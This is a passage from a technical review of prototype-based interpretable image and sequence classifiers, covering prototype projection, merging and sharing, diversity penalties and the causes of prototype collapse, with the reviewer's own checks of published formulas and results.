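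Then the score of the correct class falls by at most Δ = m′ log[(1+δ)(2−δ)], and the score of any other class rises by at most Δ. If the correct class scored at least 2Δ higher than every other class before projection, the prediction remains correct.

These conditions are demanding. The factor θ never exceeds about 0.2, so a wrong-class prototype may move by at most about a fifth of its distance to the image. With ten prototypes per class, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1, so the correct class must lead by roughly 14 to 16 points. The red-bellied woodpecker's lead over the red-cockaded woodpecker was 15.9. The bound is also loose, because Δ stays above 6.9 even as the permitted movement shrinks to zero.

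The theorem doesn't cover the training image whose patch becomes the new prototype, unless the prototype already matched that patch. The image's nearest patch z is the new prototype a, so the prototype moves the whole distance ‖z − b‖, while the theorem allows at most 41% of it. Yet this move raises the image's similarity to the prototype to its maximum, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. The required weights of 0 also differ from the −0.5 that ProtoPNet uses when it first projects its prototypes.

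Chen and colleagues argue that the cluster cost keeps prototypes from moving far when they are replaced with real patches. But the cluster cost acts only on prototypes that are the nearest of their class to some image, so a prototype that is never the nearest may have to move a long way to reach a real patch.

In practice, projection can have little effect on accuracy. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) reports results for ProtoPool, a later network in which classes share prototypes. Projection changed its accuracy on CUB from 80.8% to 80.3% with a ResNet-34 encoder, from 85.9% to 85.5% with ResNet-50, and from 81.2% to 81.5% with ResNet-152. The figures after projection equal the network's final accuracies, so they may include some recovery from refitting the last layer.

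### Merging and sharing prototypes

ProtoPNet gives every species its own prototypes, even for features that many species share. The separation cost then pushes these prototypes apart. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, which each have their own prototype for the eye. The two prototypes can be far apart in the latent space even though they show the same feature.

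ProtoPShare merges such prototypes after a ProtoPNet has finished training. Because distance in the latent space is a poor guide, it compares how strongly two prototypes p and q respond to each training image x:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (gₚ(x) − g_q(x))²

Here gₚ(x) is the max-pooled similarity of prototype p to image x. At each step, the method merges a fixed percentage of the most similar pairs. It deletes one prototype of each pair, and the class it belonged to uses the other instead, with the two sets of weights added. The formula doesn't account for where in the image each prototype responds, so in principle the method could merge prototypes of two different parts that always occur together.

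Reducing 2,000 prototypes to 400 in this way gave 74.7% accuracy on CUB with ResNet-34, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start. After each merge, Rymarczyk and colleagues refitted only the final layer. Variants that also retrained the prototypes, or the prototypes and the encoder, reached at most 65.9%.

Refitting only the final layer also preserves the link to real data. A prototype that coincided with a training patch before the merge still does afterwards, but the patch comes from just one of the species that now share the prototype. In one case, merging replaced 18 prototypes from 17 classes with a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. For most of those classes, the user sees another species' belly, and the claim that it also represents the class in question depends on the similarity formula.

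ProtoPool instead learns during training which species share prototypes. It has a pool of 202 prototypes for CUB and up to ten slots for each species. Each slot holds a probability for every prototype in the pool. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually sharpens them until each slot has a single prototype. If every slot is in use, a prototype serves about ten species on average.

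An additional loss keeps the same prototype from filling two slots of one species. For each pair of slots in a species, it adds the cosine similarity of their probabilities, which is zero only when the slots use different prototypes. Without this loss, accuracy on CUB fell from 85.5% to 82.4%. The loss doesn't compare the prototype vectors, so two nearly identical prototypes can still fill two slots of the same species.

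Rymarczyk and colleagues also changed the similarity score in ProtoPool to discourage background prototypes. Max pooling gives a high score to a prototype that resembles every patch of an image, as a patch of sky might. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity over all patches from the maximum, so a prototype scores highly only if it matches a small area much better than the rest of the image. Accuracy was almost the same with this change (85.5%) as without it (85.3%). When Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPool on CUB, its prototypes still overlapped the background more than those of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net.

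ProtoPool still uses projection, but it searches the patches of all the classes that share a prototype. Each prototype is therefore a real patch from one of those classes, and the user may again see a patch from a different species than the one being explained.

### Gaussian prototypes

A single patch can't show how much a feature varies. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) proposes MGProto, a network that replaces each point prototype with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a spread. MGProto models the patches of a class as a mixture of several Gaussians. A patch fits the class well if it lies in a dense part of this mixture, and the same distance from the mean lowers the fit less when the Gaussian is wide.

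The Gaussians are tied to the data because the mixture is fitted to training patches. In a standard Gaussian mixture, each mean is an average of the data points, weighted by the probability that each point belongs to that Gaussian. Like a cluster centre in k-means, the mean may not match any real patch, so it represents the data only approximately, whereas projection makes each prototype match a real patch exactly.

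### PIP-Net and the two views of a patch

PIP-Net's encoder gives each patch a vector of D numbers, and each of the D positions serves as a prototype, so the network stores no separate prototype vectors. A softmax makes the numbers for a patch add up to 1, so they act as probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. Max pooling over the patches then gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1 for the whole image.

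Nauta and colleagues designed this network because they doubt that images of the same class should share prototypes. In their toy task, children are happy if a picture contains the sun or a dog. A network trained to bring images of the happy class close to the same prototype could encode the sun and the dog as one prototype. It would still predict the class correctly, even though the two patches look nothing alike to a person.

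PIP-Net therefore first trains its prototypes without class labels. It creates two versions of each image by changing features such as colour, and encodes both. If z′ and z″ are the vectors for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is the average of −log(z′ · z″) over all patches. A patch's loss is zero when both vectors put all their weight on the same prototype. If both split it evenly between the same two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the vectors are identical. The loss thus rewards both agreement between the versions and assigning each patch to a single prototype.

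The network could minimize this loss by assigning every patch of every image to a single prototype. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents this. It adds up a prototype's presence scores over a batch of images, passes the sum through the tanh function, which levels off at 1, and takes the negative logarithm. A prototype absent from the batch has a very large loss. One full appearance reduces the loss to 0.27 and two reduce it to 0.04, so making a common prototype more common barely lowers the loss. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), PIP-Net adds the classification error to the loss and trains for another 60 epochs, allowing only non-negative weights between prototypes and classes.

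PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors, so it has none to project onto training patches. It illustrates each prototype with the training patches that score highest for it, so the pictures are always real. Its two losses ensure that a prototype occurs in the data and is still detected when colours change, but they don't require patches from different photographs that share a prototype to look alike. That similarity has to come from the encoder, and only measurements on real images can show whether it does.

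The positive-only weights also let PIP-Net reject unfamiliar images, since an image with no known part scores close to zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues trained a network on a dataset of cats and dogs and set its thresholds to accept 95% of the images from that dataset. The network wrongly accepted 0.9% of car images and 12.9% of bird images.

### Accuracy on the bird photographs

Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that ProtoPNet classified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped CUB photographs correctly, depending on the encoder. The same encoders without prototypes classified 74.6% to 82.3% correctly. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for both VGG encoders, which are an older design.

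Later papers report higher figures under different conditions. PIP-Net reached 82.0% with ResNet-50 and 84.3% with ConvNeXt, a newer encoder. ProtoPool reached 85.5% with a ResNet-50 first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, instead of ImageNet.

Schlinge and colleagues compared three designs more evenly. They retrained each with the same ResNet-50 encoder, ImageNet starting weights, seven-by-seven grid and cropped photographs, and kept the test photographs separate from those used to choose settings.

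| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in that image. All the accuracies are well below the published ones. Schlinge and colleagues expected this, because they kept the original loss weights but changed the image augmentation and the training schedule. Their version of PIP-Net also lacked the finer 28-by-28 grid of the original.

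PIP-Net had the highest accuracy on both the CUB bird photographs and the car photographs, so giving up projection did not lower accuracy in this comparison. But its training also differs from ProtoPNet's in several other ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects. ProtoPool was less accurate than ProtoPNet on birds but slightly more accurate on cars, at 83.3% against 82.6%, so the order of those two is less certain.

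Some of the gap between old and new figures may reflect how hard ProtoPNet is to tune. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe prototypical-part networks as highly sensitive to their training settings. They found that ProtoPNet became much less sensitive when they replaced its straight-line distance with a similarity based on the angle between vectors.

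## Penalties that push prototypes apart

R₁, R₂ and ProtoPNet's two costs don't measure how close prototypes are to each other, so they allow duplicates. A diversity penalty is an extra loss term that is larger when prototypes are close together. The published versions differ most in how strongly they push apart two nearly identical prototypes.

Networks with more prototypes than they need often learn duplicates. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes ProSeNet, a prototype network for sequences such as sentences, proteins and heartbeats. With more than two or three prototypes per class, training often produced similar or identical ones. Such duplicates clutter an explanation. For example, ProSeNet classifies "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as a negative review because it resembles two prototypes, one about good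 food with the worst service (similarity 0.69) and one about slow service (0.30). If the two prototypes were duplicates, the user would read the same reason twice.

### The inverse-log penalty

Gee and colleagues had a different reason for adding a penalty: they wanted to bring prototypes back from the edge of the data into the region where the classes overlap. Their penalty is

PDL = 1 / (log d + ε), with d = (1/m) Σⱼ min_{i>j} ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²

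Here d is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest neighbour, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. The logarithm makes the penalty shrink slowly as d grows. When d rises from 10 to 100, the penalty halves, from 0.43 to 0.22, whereas 1/d would fall tenfold.

The condition i > j restricts each prototype's nearest neighbour to prototypes with a higher number, so d depends on the numbering. For example, three prototypes on a line at 0, 1 and 10 give d = 27.3 when numbered in that order, but d = 33.7 when numbered in the order 1, 0, 10.

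Pushing prototypes apart is also an indirect way to bring them into the overlap. Two prototypes on a line segment are farthest apart at its ends, and only a third prototype would settle in the middle. The latent space of Gee and colleagues has more than 500 dimensions, so ten prototypes easily fit at its edge. Only other terms, such as R₂ or the classification error, can keep a prototype in the overlap.

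A further weakness comes from averaging the distances before taking the logarithm. If pᵢ is the nearest later-numbered neighbour of pⱼ, this pair contributes the following to the derivative with respect to pⱼ:

−2(pⱼ − pᵢ) / (m d (log d + ε)²)

Training moves pⱼ away from pᵢ by an amount proportional to the distance between them. Two prototypes 10 units apart are therefore pushed 100 times as strongly as two that are 0.1 apart, and identical prototypes are not pushed apart at all. The network can lower the penalty by moving an isolated prototype even farther away while near-duplicates stay where they are.

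### A jump in the published formula

Gee and colleagues wanted a penalty that is small for distant prototypes and large for close ones. The printed formula does this only when d is above about 1. With ε small enough to ignore, its values are:

| Average squared distance d | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | −1.44 |
| 0.9 | −9.5 |
| 0.99 | −99.5 |
| 1.01 | 100.5 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
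| 100 | 0.22 |

The denominator is zero when log d = −ε, or d = e^(−ε), just below 1. When d is larger than this, the penalty is positive and falls as the prototypes separate. When d is smaller, the penalty is negative, so a set of nearly identical prototypes with d = 0.01 has a lower penalty than a well-separated set with d = 100.

The slope with respect to d is −1/(d(log d + ε)²), which is negative on both sides of the jump, so training always pushes d upward. Prototypes that start below the jump move towards it, because the penalty falls without limit as they approach. With very small training steps, they would stop just short of d = 1. But real steps have a finite size, and the slope becomes extremely steep near the jump, so a single step could move the prototypes far past it.

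Whether this happens in practice depends on the scale of the latent space. In the digit network of Li and colleagues, prototypes start at random points in a unit cube, so each dimension adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two prototypes. In more than 500 dimensions, d therefore starts at about 80 or higher, well above the jump. But training can shrink the distances. In the trained network, two prototypes of the digit 6 are at squared distances of 0.15 and 0.29 from the same image, so the squared distance between them is at most 0.86.

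Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl reuse the penalty but drop ε and don't square the distances, which puts the jump at an average distance of exactly 1. Their version does push close pairs as hard as distant ones, because the gradient of an unsquared distance has the same magnitude for every pair.

Adding 1 inside the logarithm would remove the jump. The penalty 1/(log(1 + d) + ε) is always positive and falls as d increases from 0, where it is highest. The derivation above applies to the printed formula, so software that computes the term differently may not have this problem.

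### Results on heartbeats and breathing

To measure the effect of the penalty, Gee and colleagues use a diversity score,

Ψ = (1/Z) Σᵢ √|φᵢ|

For neighbour diversity, φᵢ is the set of prototypes whose nearest training example is i, and Z is the number of prototypes. With ten prototypes, the score is 1 if each has a different nearest example, (8 + √2)/10 = 0.94 if only two share one, and 0.32 if all ten share one.

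For class diversity, φᵢ is the set of prototypes in class i, and Z is the number of classes. Gee and colleagues give 1 as the maximum, but with ten prototypes and three classes, this formula can't give less than √10/3 ≈ 1.05, so their published scores must come from another calculation. The heartbeat scores of 0.78, 0.89 and 1.00 match 7/9, 8/9 and 9/9, which would be the share of classes with at least one prototype, averaged over three training runs. The reported spreads also fit this reading, but one breathing score of 0.84 does not.

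The heartbeat task sorts 15-second recordings into normal, mildly slow, and moderately or severely slow. The breathing task sorts 60-second recordings by the length of pauses in breathing. Both use ten prototypes.

| Weight of the penalty | Heartbeat accuracy | Neighbour diversity | Class diversity | Breathing accuracy | Neighbour diversity | Class diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 ± 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 81.4 ± 3.6% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
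| 500 | 92.7 ± 1.0% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 82.3 ± 3.8% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 ± 1.3% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 77.1 ± 0.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 93.1 ± 0.4% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 80.2 ± 2.5% | 0.97 | 0.84 |

On heartbeats, a weight of 2,000 gave the best result on all three measures. The rise in neighbour diversity from 0.83 to 0.90 is roughly equivalent to a drop from three shared pairs to one or two. If the class score measures the share of classes with a prototype, its rise from 0.78 to 1.00 matters more, because some runs without the penalty had no prototype for one of the classes.

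The breathing prototypes were already diverse without the penalty, so there was little to gain. The network with the highest accuracy had slightly lower neighbour diversity than the baseline, and the only network with a perfect neighbour score had the lowest accuracy. Gee and colleagues mention the 82.3% accuracy together with a perfect neighbour score, but no single penalty weight achieved both. They also chose the training epoch with the highest test accuracy for each network, so all the reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

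On recordings of spoken digits, a weight of 500 increased diversity on every task, and accuracy was similar to or slightly above the baseline. On heartbeats, however, weights above 10,000 made prototypes cluster again. One possible reason is that the formula pushes isolated prototypes harder than near-duplicates. Another is that prototypes far outside the data can share the same nearest training example. Gee and colleagues did not test either explanation.

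### Penalties with a margin

ProSeNet's penalty applies only to prototypes that are closer than a chosen distance d_min:

R_d = Σ_{i<j} max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)²

When the distance r between two prototypes is below the margin d_min, the penalty pushes them apart with strength 2(d_min − r). This push is strongest when the two nearly coincide and falls to zero at the margin. Pairs farther apart than the margin add nothing to the penalty, so moving an isolated prototype farther away does not reduce it.

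Ming and colleagues set the margin to 1 or 2. ProSeNet computes similarity as exp(−r²), where r is the distance between the input and a prototype. An input that matches one prototype perfectly therefore has a similarity of 0.37 to another prototype at distance 1, but only 0.02 to one at distance 2. A wider margin leaves fewer prototypes active for each input, which shortens the explanation.

ProtoryNet uses a softer margin. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, designed this network for longer texts such as reviews. It matches each sentence to its most similar prototype, which is also a sentence, and a recurrent network then reads the sequence of matches to classify the whole text. Its diversity penalty is

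L_div = σ(η(δ − d_min))

In this formula, d_min is the distance between the two closest prototypes, δ is the desired minimum distance, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues set both η and δ to 1. The penalty is then 0.73 for identical prototypes, 0.50 at the desired distance and 0.27 at twice that distance, so it fades gradually with no clear cut-off. It pushes prototypes apart most strongly at the desired distance and about a fifth less strongly when they nearly coincide.

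Only the closest pair of prototypes affects this penalty, so each training step separates just one pair, out of 19,900 if there are 200 prototypes. ProSeNet's penalty separates every close pair at once.

### Penalties on directions

Other penalties ignore the lengths of the prototype vectors and compare only their directions. Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed (2026), in *MedFormer-UR*, use one in a classifier for medical images:

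L_div = (1/|S|) Σ_{(k,l) in S} |cos(pₖ, pₗ)|^q

S is the set of prototype pairs to separate, and q is a chosen power. A higher power concentrates the penalty on very similar pairs. With q = 4, a cosine of 0.95 contributes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.5 contributes 0.06.

Because of the absolute value, the penalty treats two vectors that point in opposite directions the same as two identical ones. It is zero only when the vectors are at a right angle, which makes it similar to an orthogonality constraint. It also does little to separate near-duplicates, because the cosine barely changes when the angle between two vectors is small. With q = 2, the gradient with respect to the angle θ has magnitude |sin 2θ|, which is 1 at 45 degrees but 0.17 at 5 degrees.

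KoLeo does the reverse. Its name is short for Kozachenko–Leonenko, after an estimate of how spread out data are that uses nearest-neighbour distances. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, apply it to the prototypes of a network that they first train on unlabelled heart recordings:

L_KoLeo = −(1/K) Σₖ log min_{i≠k} ‖p̂ₖ − p̂ᵢ‖

K is the number of prototypes, and p̂ is a prototype vector rescaled to length 1, so the network can't change the penalty by enlarging or shrinking the latent space. KoLeo takes the logarithm of each distance before averaging, whereas the inverse-log penalty averages first. This difference reverses the effect on close pairs. KoLeo gives a pair at distance r a push proportional to 1/r, so closer prototypes get a stronger push. In the same angular units as before, and ignoring constant factors, the push is 0.5 at 90 degrees, 1.2 at 45 degrees and 11.5 at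 5 degrees.

The table compares how the five penalties treat a pair of prototypes.

| Penalty | Pairs it acts on | Far apart | Close | Exactly equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse log | Each prototype and its nearest later-numbered one | A push at any distance | Push weakens as the pair gets closer | No push |
| ProSeNet margin | All pairs closer than the margin | No push | Push strengthens as the pair gets closer | Highest penalty, no direction |
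| ProtoryNet margin | The closest pair | Push fades gradually | Almost constant push | Highest penalty, no direction |
| Cosine power | All pairs in the chosen set | No push at a right angle; opposite vectors count as identical | Push weakens as the pair gets closer | Highest penalty, no push |
| KoLeo | Each prototype and its nearest neighbour | Weak push | Push grows without limit | Infinite penalty, no direction |

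None of the five penalties can separate exact duplicates. "No direction" means that the two prototypes are at the same point, so the formula gives no direction in which to move them, and software returns either zero or an invalid number. This can happen in practice because projection, which ProSeNet performs every four epochs and ProtoryNet every ten, may move two prototypes onto the same training example. Something else must then separate the duplicates, such as a difference in their class weights.

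### Prototypes pushed into empty regions

A diversity penalty doesn't depend on where the data are, so it can push prototypes away from every real example. Suppose all the encoded examples lie at 0 on a line and the network has two prototypes. R₁ pulls both to 0, while ProSeNet's penalty with a margin of 1 pushes them apart. If the two terms have equal weight, the prototypes settle at −0.4 and 0.4.

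Projection would then move both back to 0, so the user would see the same example twice. The penalty has separated the vectors without making the displayed examples more diverse, so the number of different nearest examples is a better measure of diversity than the distance between prototypes.

The balance depends heavily on the weights. For proteins, Ming and colleagues use 0.1 for representativeness, which they sum over the prototypes, and 0.01 for the penalty. With these weights, each prototype in the toy example settles 0.08 from the data. The inverse-log penalty has no margin at which it stops pushing prototypes apart. With a weight of 2,000 on this penalty and the weights of 0.05 on R₁ and R₂ that Gee and colleagues took from the digit network, the same two prototypes would settle about 21 units from the data. A real network also minimizes classification error, which may keep them closer.

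Hong and colleagues saw this conflict when they trained ProtoryNet with only the accuracy and diversity terms. The prototypes tended to move away from the sentences, which made them less representative and led to overfitting. The researchers added a prototypicality term, the average distance from each sentence to its nearest prototype. This is a coverage term like R₂, but with unsquared distances.

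Like R₂, the prototypicality term has no effect on a prototype that is not the nearest to any sentence, so the diversity penalty can still push such a prototype outward. R₁ would pull it back, but ProtoryNet omits R₁ and relies on projection to return such prototypes to real sentences.

After training on Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes were not the nearest one to any sentence in the validation set, while the most common prototype matched more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues suggest that the diversity penalty caused this. Once a few prototypes cover the data, the penalty would push the rest away from them, leaving those prototypes far from all sentences. Each prototype starts on a real sentence at the centre of a cluster, which is consistent with this happening during training.

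However, the encoder could have had the same effect by gathering sentences around a few prototypes. Hong and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why ProtoryNet needs few prototypes when its encoder is also trained. Counting the unused prototypes in a network trained without the diversity penalty would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Unused prototypes are easy to remove. Hong and colleagues deleted every prototype that matched fewer than 0.5% of the sentences and retrained the layers after the prototype layer. This left 14 of the 200 prototypes, and accuracy stayed at 91.8%. The results were similar when they started with 100 or 400 prototypes, so for this task they did not need to choose the right number in advance.

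### Which prototypes should be apart

Pushing all prototypes apart can separate some that should be similar, because two classes may share a feature. By default, Sibhai and colleagues penalise similarity only between prototypes of the same class, which encourages each class's prototypes to differ. Prototypes of different classes may then coincide unless the classification error separates them.

The diversity penalty has to counteract the network's cluster loss, which rewards every prototype for resembling some patch in each image of the batch, regardless of the image's class. All the prototypes could satisfy this loss by matching the same patch of background if it occurred in every image. Sibhai and colleagues report that accuracy on breast ultrasound images rose from 80.0% with the original MedFormer to 89.3% with the new network, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison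 can't isolate the effect of the diversity penalty.

Heart recordings pose the opposite problem, because one patient can have several related conditions. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies recordings with 71 possible labels, and different kinds of heart attack often share the same abnormal wave. Its contrastive loss lets prototypes stay close if their conditions often occur together, and separates them if the conditions rarely do. An orthogonality penalty also applies to every pair, so the two terms pull related prototypes in opposite directions, and the result depends on their relative weights.

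The "diverse loss" in *Prototype Learning for Interpretable Respiratory Sound Analysis* (Ren, Nguyen and Nejdl, 2022) may make the prototypes of a class more alike. It is the average similarity between prototypes of different classes divided by the average similarity within a class, so training can lower it by separating the classes or by bringing each class's prototypes together. Ren and colleagues found similar performance with one to five prototypes per class and concluded that one was enough. The loss may have contributed to this result, since extra prototypes add little if they are alike.

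### Training with and without the penalty

The clearest evidence that a penalty reduces duplication comes from ProSeNet. Ming and colleagues trained networks on short restaurant reviews with 100 prototypes and plotted each prototype's similarity to a set of test reviews. Without the penalty, most prototypes responded to the reviews in nearly the same way. With a penalty weight of 0.01, each prototype responded to fewer reviews, and responses differed much more between prototypes.

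When Ming and colleagues sorted proteins into 100 families, the penalty also improved accuracy for every number of prototypes they tried. On the reviews, it helped only when there were many prototypes. However, they set the coverage term's weight to zero in the protein network, so nothing else directly spread the prototypes over the data. A network that already uses R₂ might gain less.

Hong and colleagues varied the weights of the diversity and prototypicality terms on hotel reviews, including zero for each. Accuracy stayed high throughout and was best when both weights were small but not zero. This suggests the terms do little harm to accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show whether they make the prototypes more diverse.

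The effect of a diversity penalty can also differ between classes. In *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Vasu, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a ProtoPNet on photographs from NASA's Curiosity rover, with ten prototypes for each of 19 classes. Many prototypes looked alike or came from the same photograph. Night Sky was the worst class, with at most about four distinct prototypes out of ten. After Vasu and colleagues added a diversity term, the prototypes for Night Sky came from noticeably more photographs. Float Rock, which already had the most diverse prototypes, did not change. Test accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 12 of the 600 test images.

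It is unclear why their term works, because the printed formula does not compare prototypes with each other. It measures the distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own class, and rewards the network for increasing that distance beyond a margin. This opposes the cluster cost, which has 20 times the weight. The score also counts source photographs rather than visible differences, so ten patches of black sky from ten photographs would count as fully diverse.

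## Why prototypes end up alike

The loss terms of the digit network and of ProtoPNet allow duplicate prototypes, but that doesn't explain what brings prototypes together. One proposed cause is that classifiers squeeze the encodings of each class into a single point late in training. Another is that the encoder and the prototypes learn from the same loss. A simpler possibility is that a class has fewer useful parts than it has prototypes.

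### The neural collapse argument

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 ordinary image classifiers on seven datasets. They kept training for hundreds of epochs, long after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at this stage because a network can always make the correct class slightly more probable.

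For each training image, they recorded the vector that feeds the final layer. Four changes occurred together:

- the vectors of each class closed in on their class average;
- the class averages moved as far apart as possible, at equal angles from each other;
- the final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average;
- the network's decision approached a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

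In neural collapse, a classifier's features for training examples of the same class converge to nearly the same point. The classifier then behaves like a prototype network with one prototype per class, so a second prototype for the same class would have nothing different to represent.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, use this finding to explain prototype collapse. Their argument has four steps:

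1. Prototype networks minimise the same classification error as ordinary classifiers, so neural collapse affects them too.
2. The patch vectors of a class therefore all approach the class average.
3. The prototypes of that class have to match these vectors, so they approach the same average.
4. The matrix of the class's prototypes falls to rank 1, which means that they all point along a single line.

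Jia and colleagues call this outcome a "geometric inevitability", and they built a network whose prototypes must stay perpendicular to prevent it.

### Whole images and patches

The third step is plausible if the second is true. If all the patches of a class had the same vector, a prototype equal to that vector would match them perfectly.

The second step is doubtful, because Papyan and colleagues studied one vector per image. ProtoPNet has 49 patch vectors per image, and its final layer receives only each prototype's highest similarity to any patch. Suppose that every image of a species has a head patch at one point in the latent space and a wing patch at another, and that there is a prototype at each point. The final layer then receives the same two similarities for every image of the species. There is no spread within the class, as neural collapse predicts, but the two prototypes remain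 distinct.

Taken literally, the second step also conflicts with how these networks behave. If every patch in a photograph had the same vector, a prototype would match the head, the wing and the sky equally well. But in Chen and colleagues' explanation for the red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matches the head and another the wing. Jia and colleagues themselves describe collapsed prototypes as crowding onto the most distinctive region, which is possible only if that region's vectors differ from the rest.

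A weaker version of the argument could still hold. *Feature Collapse* (2023) describes a separate effect in which patches that play the same role in a task, such as two different patches of grass, receive the same representation. If a red head and a spotted wing occur only in the same species, they may also play the same role for a classifier, because each is evidence for that species. Training could then merge their vectors, as it could for the sun and the dog in Nauta and colleagues' toy task.

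Neural collapse is usually incomplete even for whole images. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that the deepest features of practical networks vary less within a class than earlier features do, but usually don't converge to a single point. Training may also end too early for collapse in some prototype networks. Papyan and colleagues place the start of the late phase at 99.9% training accuracy on all their datasets except ImageNet, while Li and colleagues' car network reached only 98.2%.

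Jia and colleagues don't measure the spread of patch vectors within a class or the rank of the prototypes. A direct test would track both while training an ordinary ProtoPNet, to see whether the patch vectors converge before the prototypes do. It would need a graded measure instead of exact rank, because ten nearly parallel vectors can still have rank 10.

Their evidence comes instead from removing the perpendicularity requirement from their own network. Accuracy on CUB fell from 88.4% to 85.2%. Consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part across images, fell from 76.8% to 65.0%. The requirement helps this network, but the result doesn't show that neural collapse is the reason. Consistency also doesn't detect duplicates, since ten identical prototypes that always match the beak would get a perfect score.

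### A shortcut in self-supervised training

The evidence for the joint-training explanation comes from self-supervised image encoders, which learn without class labels. Their prototypes serve as training targets and don't need to be interpretable. Researchers judge these methods by how useful the encoder is for later tasks.

DINO, a widely used example, passes different crops of an image to two copies of the encoder, called the student and the teacher. Each copy compares its output with thousands of prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's.

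The student could match the teacher perfectly if both encoded every image as the same vector. To prevent this, DINO and related methods also push the average use of the prototypes towards a chosen distribution, usually an equal share for each. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, point out that a model can achieve equal use more easily by duplicating prototypes.

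For example, suppose that 90% of the images form one cluster, 10% form another, and the network has ten prototypes. It can place nine identical prototypes on the large cluster and one on the small cluster. The network then splits the probability for each image in the large cluster equally among the nine copies, so every prototype receives 10% of the total. This meets the target, but the network hasn't learned any distinctions within the large cluster. Consistent with this, Govindarajan and colleagues found that prototypes with more duplicates tended to attract a larger share of the images.

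*Why Prototypes Collapse* argues that prototypes become alike because one loss trains both them and the encoder. The prototypes can then drift together whenever that lowers the loss, even if they represent the data less well. The researchers tracked several methods over 100 epochs and found that, without a safeguard, two-thirds of the prototypes had collapsed after ten epochs. Neural collapse, which occurs late in training and concerns labelled classes, can't easily explain this result.

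### Why duplicates stay together

Once two prototypes are identical, the loss can't separate them. Write zᵢ for the student's encoding of image i, aᵢₖ for the probability that the student gives to prototype pₖ, and bᵢₖ for the teacher's probability. If similarity is a dot product divided by a constant τ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prototype is

(1/τ) Σᵢ (aᵢₖ − bᵢₖ) zᵢ

Two identical prototypes have the same similarity to every image, so the student gives them equal probabilities. The teacher's prototypes are running averages of the student's, so they become identical too. Every term in the sum is then the same for both prototypes, so each training step moves them by the same amount.

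This argument is exact only for exact duplicates. Near-duplicates receive slightly different updates and could still separate.

ProtoPNet has a similar symmetry. In its first training stage, all the prototypes of a class have the same fixed weights, so the classification error moves two identical prototypes equally. The cluster cost might separate them, but only if the software applies its gradient to just one of them when they tie for nearest.

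### Counts of distinct prototypes

Govindarajan and colleagues count two prototypes as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.975, which corresponds to an angle of less than 12.8 degrees. *Why Prototypes Collapse* applies this threshold to several published encoders:

| Encoder | Prototypes | Distinct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 | 1.5% |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 | 10.8% |
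| iBOT | 8,192 | 3,057 | 37.3% |
| DINOv2, whole images | 131,072 | 2,556 | 2.0% |
| DINOv2, patches | 131,072 | 110,201 | 84.1% |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 | 99.99% |

CARP compares images with random subsets of its prototypes. iBOT hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's probabilities for them. DINOv2 uses both whole-image and patch targets, with separate prototypes for each.

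Most of the prototypes in both DINO and iBOT are redundant, but the number counted as distinct depends partly on how they are grouped, since a chain of close neighbours can be divided in several ways. This may be why Govindarajan and colleagues report 984 distinct prototypes for DINO and 3,242 for iBOT with the same types of encoder.

CAPI partly separates prototype updates from encoder updates. A clustering module learns prototypes from the teacher's patch vectors and assigns each patch to one of them. The student predicts these assignments with its own prototypes, which it still trains together with its encoder. CAPI's developers designed this to stabilize training, and *Why Prototypes Collapse* credits it with keeping the prototypes distinct.

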